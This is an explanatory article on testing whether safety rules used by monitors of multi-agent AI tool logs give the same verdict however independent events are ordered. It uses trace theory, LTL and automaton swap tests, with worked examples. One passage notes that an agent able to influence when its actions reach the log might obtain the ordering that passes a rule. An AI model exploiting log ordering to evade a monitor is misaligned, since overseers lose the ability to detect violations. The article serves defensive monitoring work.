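# Checking whether an AI monitor's safety rule gives the same verdict however independent events are ordered

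## What it means for a safety rule to ignore the order of unrelated events

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, for example to read files, send messages or run programs. A monitor is a program, sometimes itself a language model, that checks a record of what one or more agents did against a safety rule. The record lists steps one after another, but several agents may work at the same time, or one agent may make several tool calls in parallel. The order of independent steps in the record is then arbitrary. If a rule's verdict depends on that order, the rule can pass one record and fail another record of the same activity. Computer scientists encountered this problem in the 1970s, when they began to reason about programs made of several processes, and the terms they developed for it apply to agents with little change.

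Suppose agent A can open confidential files and agent B can send email outside the organisation. Let r be a confidential read by A, h a hand-over of material from A to B, and e an external email by B. The events r and e are independent, because each happens the same way whether or not the other has already happened. But h is not independent of either, since what A passes on may depend on what A has read, and what B writes may depend on what B has received.

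Now suppose agent A reads a confidential file (r) and agent B emails an outsider (e) at about the same moment, with no hand-over between them. The logging software must write one entry first, so the log is either er or re. If the operator's rule forbids external email after a confidential read, er passes and re violates the rule, although neither agent did anything different.

### Events, swaps and traces

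An event is one recorded step, such as a tool call, a message or a file read. Formally, an event is a letter of a finite alphabet, here {r, h, e}, and a log is a sequence of letters. The fields of a real record can take unboundedly many values, so *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), which checks an agent's tool calls against formal contracts, allows an infinite alphabet. Someone must sort such records into finitely many kinds before the finite theory applies.

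The alphabet comes with a declaration of which kinds of event may change places. Two kinds are independent if they may swap whenever they are next to each other in a log, and dependent otherwise. Independence is symmetric, and no kind is independent of itself. *Resourceful Traces for Commuting Processes* (2025) explains dependence intuitively as the potential for two actions to interfere, for instance by writing to the same location in memory. In the example, r and e are the only independent pair. Such a declaration needs separate justification for actual tools, and a wrong one invalidates any result that relies on it.

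An adjacent swap turns a log of the form *u*ab*v* into *u*ba*v*, where a and b are independent events and *u* and *v* are any stretches of log, possibly empty. *An Algorithmic Approach for Checking Closure Properties of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Peled, Wilke and Wolper, 1997) defines two finite logs as trace equivalent if a chain of such swaps leads from one to the other. Two endless logs are trace equivalent if every finite beginning of either can be extended to a log that is trace equivalent to some finite beginning of the other. Because only neighbouring events may swap, two logs can contain the same events and still not be equivalent. For example, r and e are independent, but no chain of swaps leads from rhe to ehr, because h stands between them and cannot swap with either.

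The equivalents of a short log are easy to list by hand. Take hrreh: A hands something over, then reads two confidential files while B sends one email, and finally A hands over again. The neighbouring pairs are hr, rr, re and eh, and of these only re may swap. The result is hrerh. There the e can move left once more, past the remaining r, which gives herrh, or it can move back to where it came from. In herrh the e has reached the first h and can go no further. So the log has exactly three equivalents, counting itself:

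hrreh, hrerh, herrh.

This set is a trace, and each member is an ordering, or linearisation, of it. Mazurkiewicz works through the same example with other letters in *Introduction to Trace Theory*. The operator's rule about emails after reads rejects hrreh and hrerh but accepts herrh.

A trace can also be written as a partial order, in which some pairs of entries have no order between them. *On distributed monitoring of asynchronous systems* (2012) gives the construction. Applied to hrreh, it numbers the entries from left to right, draws an arrow from an earlier entry to a later one whenever their letters are dependent, and adds every arrow that follows by chaining. The first h then precedes everything and the last h follows everything. The two reads have a fixed order because r is dependent on itself, while e lies between the hand-overs with no arrow to or from either read. The orderings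 of the trace are all the ways of listing the five entries that respect the arrows. There are three, since e can come before, between or after the two reads. *Coarser Equivalences for Causal Concurrency* (2022) credits Mazurkiewicz with the lemma that the partial order always yields all the equivalent logs and no others.

Comparing the local records is quicker when checking by eye. Agent A takes part in r and h, and agent B in h and e. Deleting everything A took no part in from any of the three logs leaves hrrh, and doing the same for B leaves heh. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) defines equivalence the same way. Two logs are equivalent if, for every set of mutually dependent letters, deleting all other letters leaves the same sequence in both. Mazurkiewicz compares joining partial local records to the work of historians, and taking complete observations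 and keeping only what they all agree on to the work of physicists. He proves that both methods arrive at the same order.

Much of the literature on AI agents uses "trace" to mean a plain log, which records a single ordering of events, whereas a Mazurkiewicz trace is what all the orderings share. The "tool-call trace" of *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* is the ordered sequence of tool-call events that an agent emits. In *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) start from sequential records, which obscure which steps could have run in parallel, and try to infer the underlying partial order. Other work on agents begins with the partial order. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026), each agent has its own line of events, and a message connects the sender's line to the receiver's. A hand-over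 in that model is two events, a send and a receipt, which the letter h combines into one.

### Rules as sets of logs

Mathematically, a rule is the set of logs it accepts, called a "language". A rule is trace-closed if, for every trace, it accepts either all of its orderings or none. Equivalently, as Peled and colleagues put it, the rule must be a union of whole equivalence classes. Leucker calls a formula with this property "trace consistent".

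There are two standard notations for writing rules. One is the finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a log one event at a time, changes state according to a fixed table, and accepts the log if it ends in a state marked as accepting. Three states are enough for the operator's rule: "no read yet", "a read has occurred" and "violated". An r moves the machine from "no read yet" to "a read has occurred", and an e then moves it to "violated". In all other cases the state stays the same. The machine accepts er, which leaves it in "a read has occurred", and rejects re, which leaves it in "violated".

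The other notation is linear temporal logic, LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false at a position in a log, and a log satisfies the formula if it is true at the first position. The letter r, used as a formula, is true where the event is r. The main operators are these:

- G φ ("always"): φ is true here and at every later position.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true here or at some later position.
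- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true here or at some later position, and φ is true at every position from here up to that one.
- X φ ("next"): there is a next position, and φ is true there.

The modeller chooses what counts as the next position. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* gives each agent action one position and records the tool's reply as part of the call, so the "next" operator X refers to the next action, not the reply.

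With r, h and e, these operators express three rules that differ in how strictly they constrain the order of events. The operator's rule is the log-order rule.

| Rule | In words | In LTL | er | re | rhe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-order | No external email after a confidential read | G(r → G ¬e) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Hand-over | No read, then hand-over, then email, in that order, with other events allowed between | ¬F(r ∧ F(h ∧ F e)) | accepts | accepts | rejects |
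| Budget | At most two external emails | ¬F(e ∧ X F(e ∧ X F e)) | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The budget rule needs X because F includes the present position. Without it a single email would count as all three.

Each of the three is a safety rule in the technical sense, which means that once a log has broken it, no later event can undo the violation. Leucker's monitor returns "violated" for a log when every endless continuation breaks the rule, "satisfied" when every endless continuation keeps it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For rules like these three, an acceptance only means "no violation so far", since a forbidden email may still come. The rule "every hand-over eventually gets an acknowledgement" is not a safety rule, because the acknowledgement may still arrive however long the log has grown. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, characterised the policies that a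 mechanism can enforce by watching a system run, and introduced automata that specify exactly that class.

The pair er and re is enough to show that the log-order rule is not trace-closed. The hand-over rule is closed because a swap never moves an r past an h or an h past an e. If a log has a read, then a hand-over, then an email, those three events stay in that order through any chain of swaps. Swaps are reversible, so they cannot create the pattern either. The budget rule is closed because swaps don't change the number of emails.

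A closed rule can still depend on the order of events, provided that dependence between the events fixes that order. The hand-over rule, which is entirely about order, is closed for this reason. Whether a rule is closed therefore depends on which kinds of event are declared independent. If no two kinds are independent, every trace contains a single log and every rule is closed. If all different kinds are independent, only rules about how many events of each kind occur are closed. The log-order rule then fails, and so does the hand-over rule, because it rejects rhe but accepts the reordered log reh.

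A rule can fail closure without being a mistake. An organisation may want outgoing email to stop as soon as anyone opens a certain file. The order of r and e then matters, and the declaration should record that. Still, Peled and colleagues remark that one can expect a well-specified property to be trace-closed, which seems right as a guess about what most people intend. LTL does not guarantee closure. An author can write the log-order rule in it as easily as the hand-over rule, and nothing in the syntax marks the difference.

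### Where the idea came from

*Commutation and Rearrangements* (Cartier and Foata, 2006), a reissue of a 1969 French monograph, studies sequences in which some pairs of letters commute and others do not. Cartier and Foata wanted to extend the MacMahon Master Theorem, a result in combinatorics, to variables that do not all commute. The same algebra later turned out to model parallel computation.

Antoni Mazurkiewicz applied the idea to concurrent programs in a 1977 report for Aarhus University, *Concurrent Program Schemes and their Interpretations*. He took the result of a program scheme to be a set of traces, each a partially ordered set of symbol occurrences. (*On distributed monitoring of asynchronous systems* credits both him and Robert Keller with describing concurrency by a fixed independence relation.) The usual approach at the time was interleaving, which treats two concurrent actions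 as a choice of which to do first. In his later introduction to the theory, Mazurkiewicz objects that "choice" can then mean either a choice between actions that exclude each other or that the order of independent actions is unknown. A database manager has to distinguish the two because it must let transactions run concurrently when they don't interfere and keep them in order when they do.

The same introduction contains an argument that could also apply to monitors. Several observers watch one concurrent process, and each sees a sequence of events. If two of them report opposite orders for the same pair of events, Mazurkiewicz concludes that the process did not order those events and that the disagreement comes only from the observers' different positions. Two events are really ordered if every possible observer would see them in the same order.

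### Why model checkers and monitors need closed rules

Closure first became a practical concern in model checking, the automatic examination of all the runs a program could have. Ten reads and ten emails with no hand-over among them form one trace with 184,756 orderings. Methods known as partial-order reduction avoid most of the work by exploring only some runs, chosen to include at least one ordering from each class. This is valid only if the rule gives the same verdict on every ordering in a class. If the model checker explores er and skips re, it will report that the system obeys the log-order rule, even though the system can produce a run that breaks it.

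Peled and colleagues report that earlier tools guarded against this by treating additional pairs of events as dependent, for example all those that could affect the truth of the property, and so lost much of the reduction. They propose instead to check whether the property is closed and, if it is, to use the full reduction.

A model checker chooses which orderings to examine and can fall back on examining all of them, but a monitor receives only the ordering that scheduling, network delay and the logging software happened to produce. As Leucker describes the contrast, the verifier does not control the monitored system, and the monitor must be ready for any ordering of independent actions. The monitor also does not see the other possible orderings. The mechanisms in *Enforceable Security Policies* observe only the steps of the current execution, which do not reveal what other executions were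 possible.

Under the log-order rule, the monitor can raise an alarm on one day and not on another, even though the same two agents did the same work on both. An engineer who replays the run to investigate may get the other ordering and find nothing wrong. Two monitors fed by separate log collectors can disagree about the same run. Worse, an agent that can partly control when its actions reach the log might be able to produce the ordering that passes.

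Better timekeeping is often not an option. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from three collections of agent data, AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, through a temporal-logic monitor. They found that these collections never record timestamps. A monitor working from such data can determine what came first only from each entry's position in the log.

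A monitor that also has information about which events are independent can do better by working out the other possible orderings. *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* (2023) belongs to a line of work that generalises in this way from one observed run to its possible reorderings, which takes extra computation. Leucker prefers that the rule's author account for concurrency from the start, so that the rule does not depend on how independent actions were scheduled. If the rule is trace-closed, the monitor needs to check only the log it has, because every other ordering of that trace would get the same verdict.

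## Listing the events and deciding which pairs may be swapped

Testing a rule for closure requires a declaration of independent pairs. To write one, someone lists the kinds of event and decides, for each pair, whether the two may be swapped.

*Symbolic Partial-Order Execution for Testing Multi-Threaded Programs* (2020) sets out the usual standard. Two actions commute in a state if neither enables or disables the other and doing both leads to the same state in either order. A declaration is valid if every pair it lists as independent commutes in every reachable state. A declaration with no independent pairs is therefore always valid, and removing pairs from a valid declaration leaves it valid. Determining exactly which pairs commute takes a lot of computation, so verification tools use what *Unfolding-based Partial Order Reduction* (2015) calls sound under-approximations, which may omit pairs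 that commute but never include a pair that does not.

With language models, the state has to include what each agent has seen, because the agent's next step depends on it. The rule under test should not affect which pairs of events count as independent. *Local State Space Analysis to Assist Partial Order Reduction* (2020) describes independent steps as ones whose order the specification cannot distinguish, but using that definition in a closure test would assume that the rule gives the same verdict in either order, which is what the test is meant to check. If an operator marks two commuting events as dependent because their order matters to the organisation, the verdict is only as reliable as the log's record of that order.

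### Naming the events

*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, represents a call by its tool name, arguments, result and position in the log. A swap relation must omit the position, because swapping changes it, and must include the agent's name when several agents share a log. The designer then sorts arguments and results into finitely many classes, such as "file under src" and "file under docs", or "tests passed" and "tests failed".

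Event names need at least as much detail as the rule uses. The log-order rule needs names that separate confidential reads from ordinary ones and external email from internal. Finer names can reveal more independent pairs, but the list of pairs grows quickly, from 15 with six names to 780 with forty. The designer also has to choose whether an event marks when a call was issued or when it took effect, because parallel calls can take effect in a different order from the one in which they were issued, as *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) documents.

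### Marking the dependent pairs

Two kinds of event are dependent if any of these holds:

- The same agent performs both.
- Both touch the same resource, and at least one of them changes it.
- One uses data that the other produced.
- Nobody can tell whether they commute.

The same-agent condition applies because the model normally chooses each call after seeing the results of earlier ones. Parallel calls within one turn are an exception, because the model issues them all before it sees any of their results. To let these calls swap, the designer can record each model turn as a separate event, dependent on all of that agent's calls, and decide whether two calls depend on each other only by the resources and data they use. Independent calls within a turn can then swap, but no call can move into another turn. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026) uses a coarser criterion, running calls to the same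 tool instance one at a time and allowing independent tools to run in parallel. Whether two calls share a tool is a poor guide to whether they share a resource, since two different tools can write to the same file.

For the resource condition, each event needs a footprint, a list of what it reads and writes. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), tools declare their footprints, and the program that runs the calls runs each write before any later read or write of an overlapping resource. A read and a later write to an overlapping resource are also dependent, because swapping them would make the read return the new value. *Atomix* (2026) points out that locks held for one call at a time don't cover the time an agent spends planning between its read and its write, so another agent can write during that time.

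Two reads can normally be swapped, but two writes to the same resource normally cannot, for reasons that depend on the type of write. *CoAgent* (2026) distinguishes blind writes, which replace a value regardless of what it was, from writes that build on the existing value, such as appending a line. Swapping two blind writes changes which value remains, while swapping two appends changes the order of the lines.

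In *Verse*, Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) prove the resource condition for a similar kind of system, a model of cars and drones that react to one another through sensors. They show that if no agent's move changes anything another agent observes, two moves available at the same moment lead to the same state in either order. In their model, each agent writes only its own variables. Coding agents share files, so the condition must also cover two agents writing to the same file.

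Data flow is harder to see in a log. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes using a document from depending on it. A call did not depend on a document in the model's context if the document provably makes no difference to the call's arguments when the run is replayed. Because a language model's output can vary between replays, a few identical replays are weak evidence that two events are independent.

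### An example with two coding agents

Suppose one agent, the Coder, repairs a parser while another, the Tester, checks the result. The specification is a wiki page outside the project folder. The Coder's notes go straight into the Tester's context.

| Event | Agent and call | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Coder reads the specification | wiki page | nothing |
| c2 | Coder edits the parser | parser file | parser file |
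| c3 | Coder sends a note naming tests to run | nothing | the note |
| t1 | Tester reads the specification | wiki page | nothing |
| t2 | Tester installs a package | package registry | environment, perhaps project files |
| t3 | Tester runs the tests named in the note | parser file, environment | results file |

The six pairs that belong to a single agent are dependent. The nine pairs across agents come out as follows.

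| | t1 | t2 | t3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **c1** | independent: both only read | independent: nothing shared | independent: nothing shared |
| **c2** | independent: nothing shared | dependent: install script may alter the parser file | dependent: tests read the parser file |
| **c3** | independent: nothing shared | independent: nothing shared | dependent: the note supplies the test names |

Six of the fifteen pairs may therefore be swapped. The entry for c2 and t2 is a guess, which reading the install script could settle. Running both orders in a sandbox from the same starting state would also help. The pair is dependent if the outcomes differ by more than ordinary run-to-run variation, but matching outcomes are evidence only about the states tested.

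### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the team requires a test run at some point after every edit of the parser. This rule is closed under the table because c2 and t3 cannot be swapped. If someone declared them independent, the closure test would reject the rule and give the logs c2 t3 and t3 c2 as a witness, even though the tests in the second log ran on the old code. The rule's author might then weaken a sound rule unnecessarily. Any later method that reorders logs using that declaration would also judge runs by orderings that could not have happened.

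Suppose the team forbids any edit of the parser before the Tester has read the specification. This rule accepts t1 c2 but rejects c2 t1, although the two events are independent, so it is not closed. If someone had wrongly marked them dependent, the rule would pass the test and nothing would draw attention to the error.

Treating doubtful pairs as dependent prevents false "independent" labels but makes false "dependent" labels more likely. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent system for research groups, defends the opposite default for scheduling. The system's tools run in parallel unless they carry a flag, and eleven do. *MuninAI* argues that a forgotten flag produces a visible duplicate write or lost update in the next integration test, whereas running tools one at a time by default would slow the system without producing an error to investigate. Similarly, in a closure test, a false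 "independent" label produces a witness that someone can inspect, while a false "dependent" label produces nothing.

A designer can deal with this by running the closure test twice, once treating the doubtful pairs as dependent and once as independent. A rule that is closed when more pairs may be swapped is also closed when fewer may. So if the rule passes with the doubtful pairs independent, it is closed whichever of them are really dependent. If it fails even with them dependent, it is not closed in any case. If it passes only with them dependent, the designer has to find out which pairs really are. For example, the rule "no parser edit before the package is installed" passes if c2 and t2 are dependent and fails otherwise, so somebody has to read the install script. When generating reorderings, the designer should treat doubtful pairs as dependent.

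### How recent work on agents obtains the relation

Filling in such a table by hand is feasible for six events but not for thousands of tools. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, needed dependencies among 50,011 tools in order to train a small language model to plan parallel calls. They shortlisted pairs whose descriptions looked compatible, then had three language models vote on each pair, with a fourth to break ties. The judges saw each tool's description, required arguments and output fields, and chose among four classes:

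- **Value:** one tool has a required argument that only the other's output can supply, such as an identifier.
- **State:** one tool needs something that the other creates or changes, as adding a table needs the document to exist.
- **Soft:** the tools often come in this order, but the later one can run from the user's request alone.
- **None:** each can run without the other.

A dependency entered the graph if its combined score reached 0.7. The 3,366,913 judgments produced 43,087 value or state dependencies and 104,416 soft ones. For a swap relation, the value and state classes mean dependent and the soft class means doubtful. A pair classed as "none" may still be unsafe to swap, because the classes describe what one call needs from another. Two calls that overwrite the same file need nothing from each other, so they could easily be classed as "none", and so could a read and a later overwrite.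 The judges also saw only a shortlist, less than 0.3 per cent of the about 1.25 billion pairs of tools, and the remaining pairs have no recorded dependency only because they were never judged.

Yue and colleagues do not report how accurate the dependency labels are. They compared only a different judge, which grades final answers, with human annotators, on 100 runs. When they removed the training reward that scores plans against the graph, success on the ToolBench benchmark fell from 49.66 to 44.56 per cent. This is some indirect evidence that the graph is useful, but it is far from showing that a given pair of events can safely be swapped.

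Logs of past runs can also help determine which pairs may be swapped. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns what normal runs look like, then looks for anomalies in agents' tool calls. Its algorithm first assigns each tool a level based on the tool's earliest position in any run, then adjusts the levels as more runs come in. Tools on the same level count as interchangeable. In the paper's clinic example, an agent that has analysed a patient's symptoms may consult the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools in either order, so the two share a level. The formal definition also requires that both orders appear in the logs.

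With the model GPT-OSS-120B, the method reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed anomalies and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.948 on the clinic data and 0.936 on procurement data. Without the levels, the clinic score fell to 0.499. In a company's internal attack exercise, the method caught 132 of 140 planted path anomalies. These figures measure anomaly detection, not whether swapping two tools on a level leaves the outcome unchanged. Seeing both orders in normal runs does not establish this, because two agents' writes to a shared file will also appear in both orders. The method never withdraws a relation it has found, so a single mislabelled run can leave two tools permanently and wrongly marked as independent.

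Li and colleagues, in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, use a statistical model instead. They treat the successful runs of one task as orderings of a single hidden partial order. They assume that at each step an agent picks an action whose prerequisites are complete, favouring those that unlock the most later work, with a small chance of error. They then use sampling to estimate the probability of each constraint of the form "a before b". When the true order is unknown, they keep every constraint with a probability of at least one third, a low threshold that favours extra constraints over missing ones. For an agent that executes the result, an extra constraint only slows the run somewhat, while a missing one can crash it.

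Accuracy depends heavily on how varied the logs are. On six cloud-provisioning tasks, Li and colleagues report F1 scores for recovered constraints of 0.95 and 0.857 in two comparisons where the logs showed every truly independent pair in both orders. When only 80 per cent of those pairs appeared in both orders, the score was 0.413. On a scientific workflow with 41 tasks and fairly varied logs, the method found 44 of 48 true constraints and added 20 false ones. A monitor's logs may well be less varied than this, since a tool that is consistently faster than another will nearly always finish first.

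The output orders the steps of one task, so it must also be converted into a relation between kinds of event. Steps with no order between them suggest independent kinds, and steps with a direct link suggest dependent ones. Steps ordered only through other steps may be of either sort. In the log rhe, r precedes e only because of the hand-over between them, and r and e are still independent. If every ordered pair were counted as dependent, the check would miss the swap that shows the log-order rule's verdict depends on the order of independent events.

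All three methods are better at proposing entries for the table than at confirming them. *TraceCompiler* (2026) recovers dependencies from recorded runs and keeps the evidence for each one. This practice is worth copying because a reviewer who can see why a pair is marked dependent can correct the entry when the tools change.

### What a fixed relation cannot express

Leucker describes independence as static, meaning that two names are either always independent or never independent. But two calls to a file-writing tool commute if they write to different files and usually conflict if they write to the same one. *Automatic Generation of Precise and Useful Commutativity Conditions (Extended Version)* (2018) generates formulas that describe when a pair of data structure operations commutes, in terms of their arguments, return values and starting state. A fixed relation between names can't express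 such a formula. The usual fix is to split "write" into more specific names, such as "write under src" and "write under docs", so that only writes within the same folder remain dependent.

Whether two events commute can depend on the current state. Two payments from one account commute if the balance covers both, but if it covers only one, whichever comes first succeeds and the other fails. Finer event names can help here too, for example by separating payments made with ample funds from those made near the limit, but only if swapping two events leaves their names unchanged. If swapping two payments changes which one the log records as refused, the pair has to stay dependent. *Theory and Algorithms for Partial Order Based Reduction in Planning* (2011) uses a form of commuting that is not symmetric, so one action may be able to move past another but not the reverse. A symmetric independence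 relation has to treat such a pair as dependent.

Asynchronous messages are a common one-way case. Let s be "A sends a message" and q be "B receives a message", with messages arriving in the order A sent them. In the log ssqq, A sends two messages before B receives either. The second s and the first q belong to different messages, so they could have happened in the opposite order, giving sqsq. But the first s and the first q cannot swap, because B cannot receive a message before A has sent it. If s and q are dependent, ssqq and sqsq belong to different traces even though they are orderings of the same activity. If s and q are independent, swaps lead to qssq, in which B receives a message before A has sent one.

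Numbering the messages solves this by making s1 and q1 dependent, while s2 and q1 are independent. The alphabet stays finite if there is a limit on how many messages can be waiting at once. With at most five waiting, five numbers used in rotation are enough, because the sixth message cannot go out until B has received the first. The other usual solution is to replace the fixed relation with a message sequence chart, which draws an arrow from each send to its own receipt. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) applies these charts to language-model agents.

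## Testing a finite-state rule by swapping adjacent events

Declaring which pairs of events are independent determines which logs are equivalent. A rule can't be checked by going through every log, because there are infinitely many and a single trace can have a very large number of orderings. Peled and colleagues prove a lemma showing that a tester only has to compare logs that differ by one swap of adjacent independent events. When the rule is a finite automaton, this takes a few table look-ups for each state and each independent pair.

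### The one-swap lemma

By the lemma, a rule on finite logs is not trace-closed exactly when swapping one pair of adjacent independent events changes its verdict on some log. In symbols, there are independent events a and b and possibly empty stretches of log *u* and *v* such that the rule accepts *u*ab*v* and rejects *u*ba*v*.

If such a pair of logs exists, the two logs are equivalent but get different verdicts, so the rule is not closed. Conversely, suppose the rule is not closed. Then it accepts some log *x* and rejects an equivalent log *y*. By the definition of equivalence, a chain of logs leads from *x* to *y*, each one swap away from the next. Because the chain starts with an accepted log and ends with a rejected one, some accepted log in it is immediately followed by a rejected one, and these two logs differ by a single swap.

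For example, in the chain hrreh, hrerh, herrh, only the second swap changes the verdict of the log-order rule (no external email after a confidential read). The pair hrerh and herrh is therefore a witness by itself.

The proof doesn't use an automaton, so the lemma holds for any rule that gives a definite verdict on every finite log. The lemma also avoids a problem with the more obvious test of collecting all reorderings of the accepted logs and checking whether the rule rejects any of them. For example, a very small automaton can check a rule that accepts only the empty log, re, rere, rerere and so on. But the reorderings of these logs are all the logs of reads and emails with equally many of each, and no finite automaton can recognise that set, because it would have to count without limit. Peled and colleagues give the same example with other letters.

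A tester also cannot always find out in advance whether a finite automaton can recognise the set of reorderings. According to *Reordering Derivatives of Trace Closures of Regular Languages (Full Version)* (2019), an algorithm can decide this only if the independence relation is transitive once every event also counts as related to itself. The declaration for r, h and e meets this condition, but the one for the Coder and the Tester does not, because reading the specification (c1) is independent of both t1 and t2, which depend on each other. Testing for closure does not require an answer, because the one-swap lemma lets the tester check it without building the set.

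### From single swaps to single states

Infinitely many logs *u*ab*v* still remain. An automaton, however, keeps nothing of the prefix *u* except the state it has reached. Write δ(q, *w*) for the state in which the automaton ends if it starts in state q and reads *w*. The test is then that, for every state q and every independent pair (a, b),

δ(q, ab) = δ(q, ba).

An automaton with this property is called I-diamond, where I is the independence relation, because the four transitions involved form a diamond when drawn. *Quadratic Equations in Graph Products of Groups and the Exponent of Periodicity* (2026) defines the property for deterministic and complete automata, in which every state has exactly one next state for every event.

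If the automaton passes, the rule is closed. Take any two logs *u*ab*v* and *u*ba*v* that differ by one permitted swap. After *u*, the automaton is in the same state q for both. Because it passed the test, it reaches the same state from q after *ab* as after *ba*, so reading *v* gives the same verdict. By the lemma, no witness exists. *From Trees to Tree-Like* (Lehaut, Muscholl and Piterman, 2026) uses this half of the result and extends it to longer stretches. If every event in one stretch is independent of every event in another, all interleavings of the two lead to the same state. The 184,756 orderings of ten reads and ten emails would therefore all leave such a monitor in one state, and it would give them all the same verdict whatever events followed.

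The converse needs a minimal automaton, one with the fewest states among all complete deterministic automata for the rule. Each state in a minimal automaton can be reached by some log, since otherwise one could delete it. Any two different states also have a continuation that the automaton accepts from one and rejects from the other, since otherwise one could merge them. Suppose the test fails, so that ab and ba lead from q to different states p and p′. Choose a prefix *u* that reaches q and a suffix *v* that separates p from p′. Then *u*ab*v* and *u*ba*v* get different verdicts, so the rule is not closed. The minimal automaton of a closed rule therefore always passes the test, as Chaturvedi and Gelderie also state in *Weak ω-Regular Trace Languages* (2014).

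### The log-order rule fails at its start state

The three states of the log-order automaton are N (no read yet), R (a read has occurred) and V (violated). The automaton is minimal because V is the only rejecting state and a single e distinguishes N from R. The table gives every transition, followed by the check for the one independent pair.

| State | On r | On h | On e | Reading re | Reading er | Same end? |
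|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | R | N | N | N → R → V | N → N → R | no |
| R | R | R | V | R → R → V | R → V → V | yes |
| V | V | V | V | V → V → V | V → V → V | yes |

The rule fails the swap test only in state N. Once a read has occurred, any email is a violation, wherever it falls among further reads. Before the first read, order matters because re leads to V, which rejects, while er leads to R, which accepts. The witness is the pair re and er. It needs no prefix because N is the start state, and no suffix because V and R already give different verdicts.

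### The hand-over rule passes every check

The automaton for the hand-over rule tracks how much of the forbidden pattern (read, hand-over, email) has appeared in order. State 0 means none of it, 1 means a read, 2 means a read and then a hand-over, and 3 means the whole pattern, which is a violation. The start state is 0, and only state 3 rejects. An email leads to rejection from state 2 but not from states 0 or 1, and a hand-over followed by an email leads to rejection from state 1 but not from state 0. No two states are equivalent, so this automaton is minimal too.

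| State | On r | On h | On e | Reading re | Reading er | Same end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 → 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 → 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 → 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 → 1 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 → 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 → 3 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 → 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 → 3 | yes |

All four checks succeed, so the rule is closed. Closure guarantees the same verdict on equivalent logs, but a live monitor may raise the alarm at different times because the intermediate states can differ, as they do in the checks from states 0 and 2. From state 2, a monitor that receives errr raises the alarm at the first entry, while one that receives rrre raises it at the fourth. Both give the same verdict once they have read all four entries.

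Because the automaton passes, the agents can also share the monitoring. Wiesław Zielonka showed how to turn any I-diamond deterministic automaton into a set of local monitors, one per agent, that exchange information only at events in which several agents take part. For the hand-over rule, these monitors are easy to build by hand. A's monitor records whether A has read a confidential file and passes this on to B's monitor at a hand-over. If A has read one, B's monitor treats any later external email as a violation. No such monitors exist for the log-order rule, since A's read and B's email involve no exchange that could show which came first. In general the local monitors can be very large, but Lehaut and colleagues show that when the agents communicate along a tree-like structure, each monitor's states need only be pairs of states from the original automaton. A four-state rule then gives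 sixteen states per monitor, compared with two for A and three for B in the version built by hand.

### Why the automaton should be minimal and complete

Programmers often write monitors that track more than the rule needs. Suppose someone splits state 3 of the hand-over automaton in two, so that the dashboard can show whether the violation is the latest entry (3a) or an earlier one (3b). An email in state 2 now leads to 3a, and any further event leads from 3a to 3b, where the monitor stays. From state 2, re ends in 3a and er ends in 3b. The test fails because these states are different, even though both reject every continuation and the rule has not changed. Leftover states that no log can reach may also cause false failures.

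If an automaton passes the test, its rule is closed, whether or not the automaton is minimal. *Synthesising Asynchronous Automata from Fair Specifications* (Bérard, Monmege and colleagues, 2025) calls the diamond property a sufficient condition for closure. Baudru and Morin observe in *Polynomial Synthesis of Asynchronous Automata* that every closed finite-state rule has some deterministic automaton with the property. That automaton may not be the one the programmer wrote.

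Missing transitions can cause the opposite mistake. Many programs leave out the violated state and stop when no transition applies. Without V, the log-order automaton has no transition for e from R, so starting from N, er ends in R while re halts partway. A tool that compares end states only when both orders run to completion would skip this case and pass the rule. The fix is to add a rejecting state that the automaton never leaves and send every missing transition there before testing.

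### Turning a failure into a witness

A failed check identifies a state q and a pair of events a and b, which may mean little to the person who wrote the rule. Two searches turn this result into a pair of complete logs. A breadth-first search from the start state finds the shortest prefix *u* that reaches q. The other search starts from the two end states p and p′ and applies the same events to both until exactly one of the resulting states is accepting. Those events form the suffix *v*, and the witness is the pair of logs *u*ab*v* and *u*ba*v*.

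Both searches are needed if someone wrongly declares h independent of r and e in the hand-over rule. In state 0, rh leads to state 2 and hr leads to state 1. Both states accept, so the logs rh and hr get the same verdict. Adding an email to each log produces a witness, because the rule rejects rhe but accepts hre. For h and e, the check fails in state 1, which a read reaches from state 0. From state 1, the sequence he leads to state 3, which rejects, and eh leads to state 2, which accepts. The witness is therefore rhe and reh, with no suffix needed.

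If a rule's minimal automaton has *n* states, a witness needs at most 2*n* − 1 events per log, or at most seven for the hand-over rule. The shortest prefix to any state has at most *n* − 1 events, because it never visits a state twice. Any two distinct states give different verdicts after some suffix of at most *n* − 2 events, and the swapped pair adds two more. The rule's author can read logs this short and say whether they should get different verdicts.

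The search for a suffix also makes minimisation unnecessary. If the search checks every pair of states reachable from the pair (p, p′) and finds no difference, then p and p′ are equivalent and the failure was a false alarm, like the split between 3a and 3b. A tester who checks only reachable states and searches for a suffix after every failure therefore gets an exact answer from any complete deterministic automaton.

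### The complete list of failing pairs

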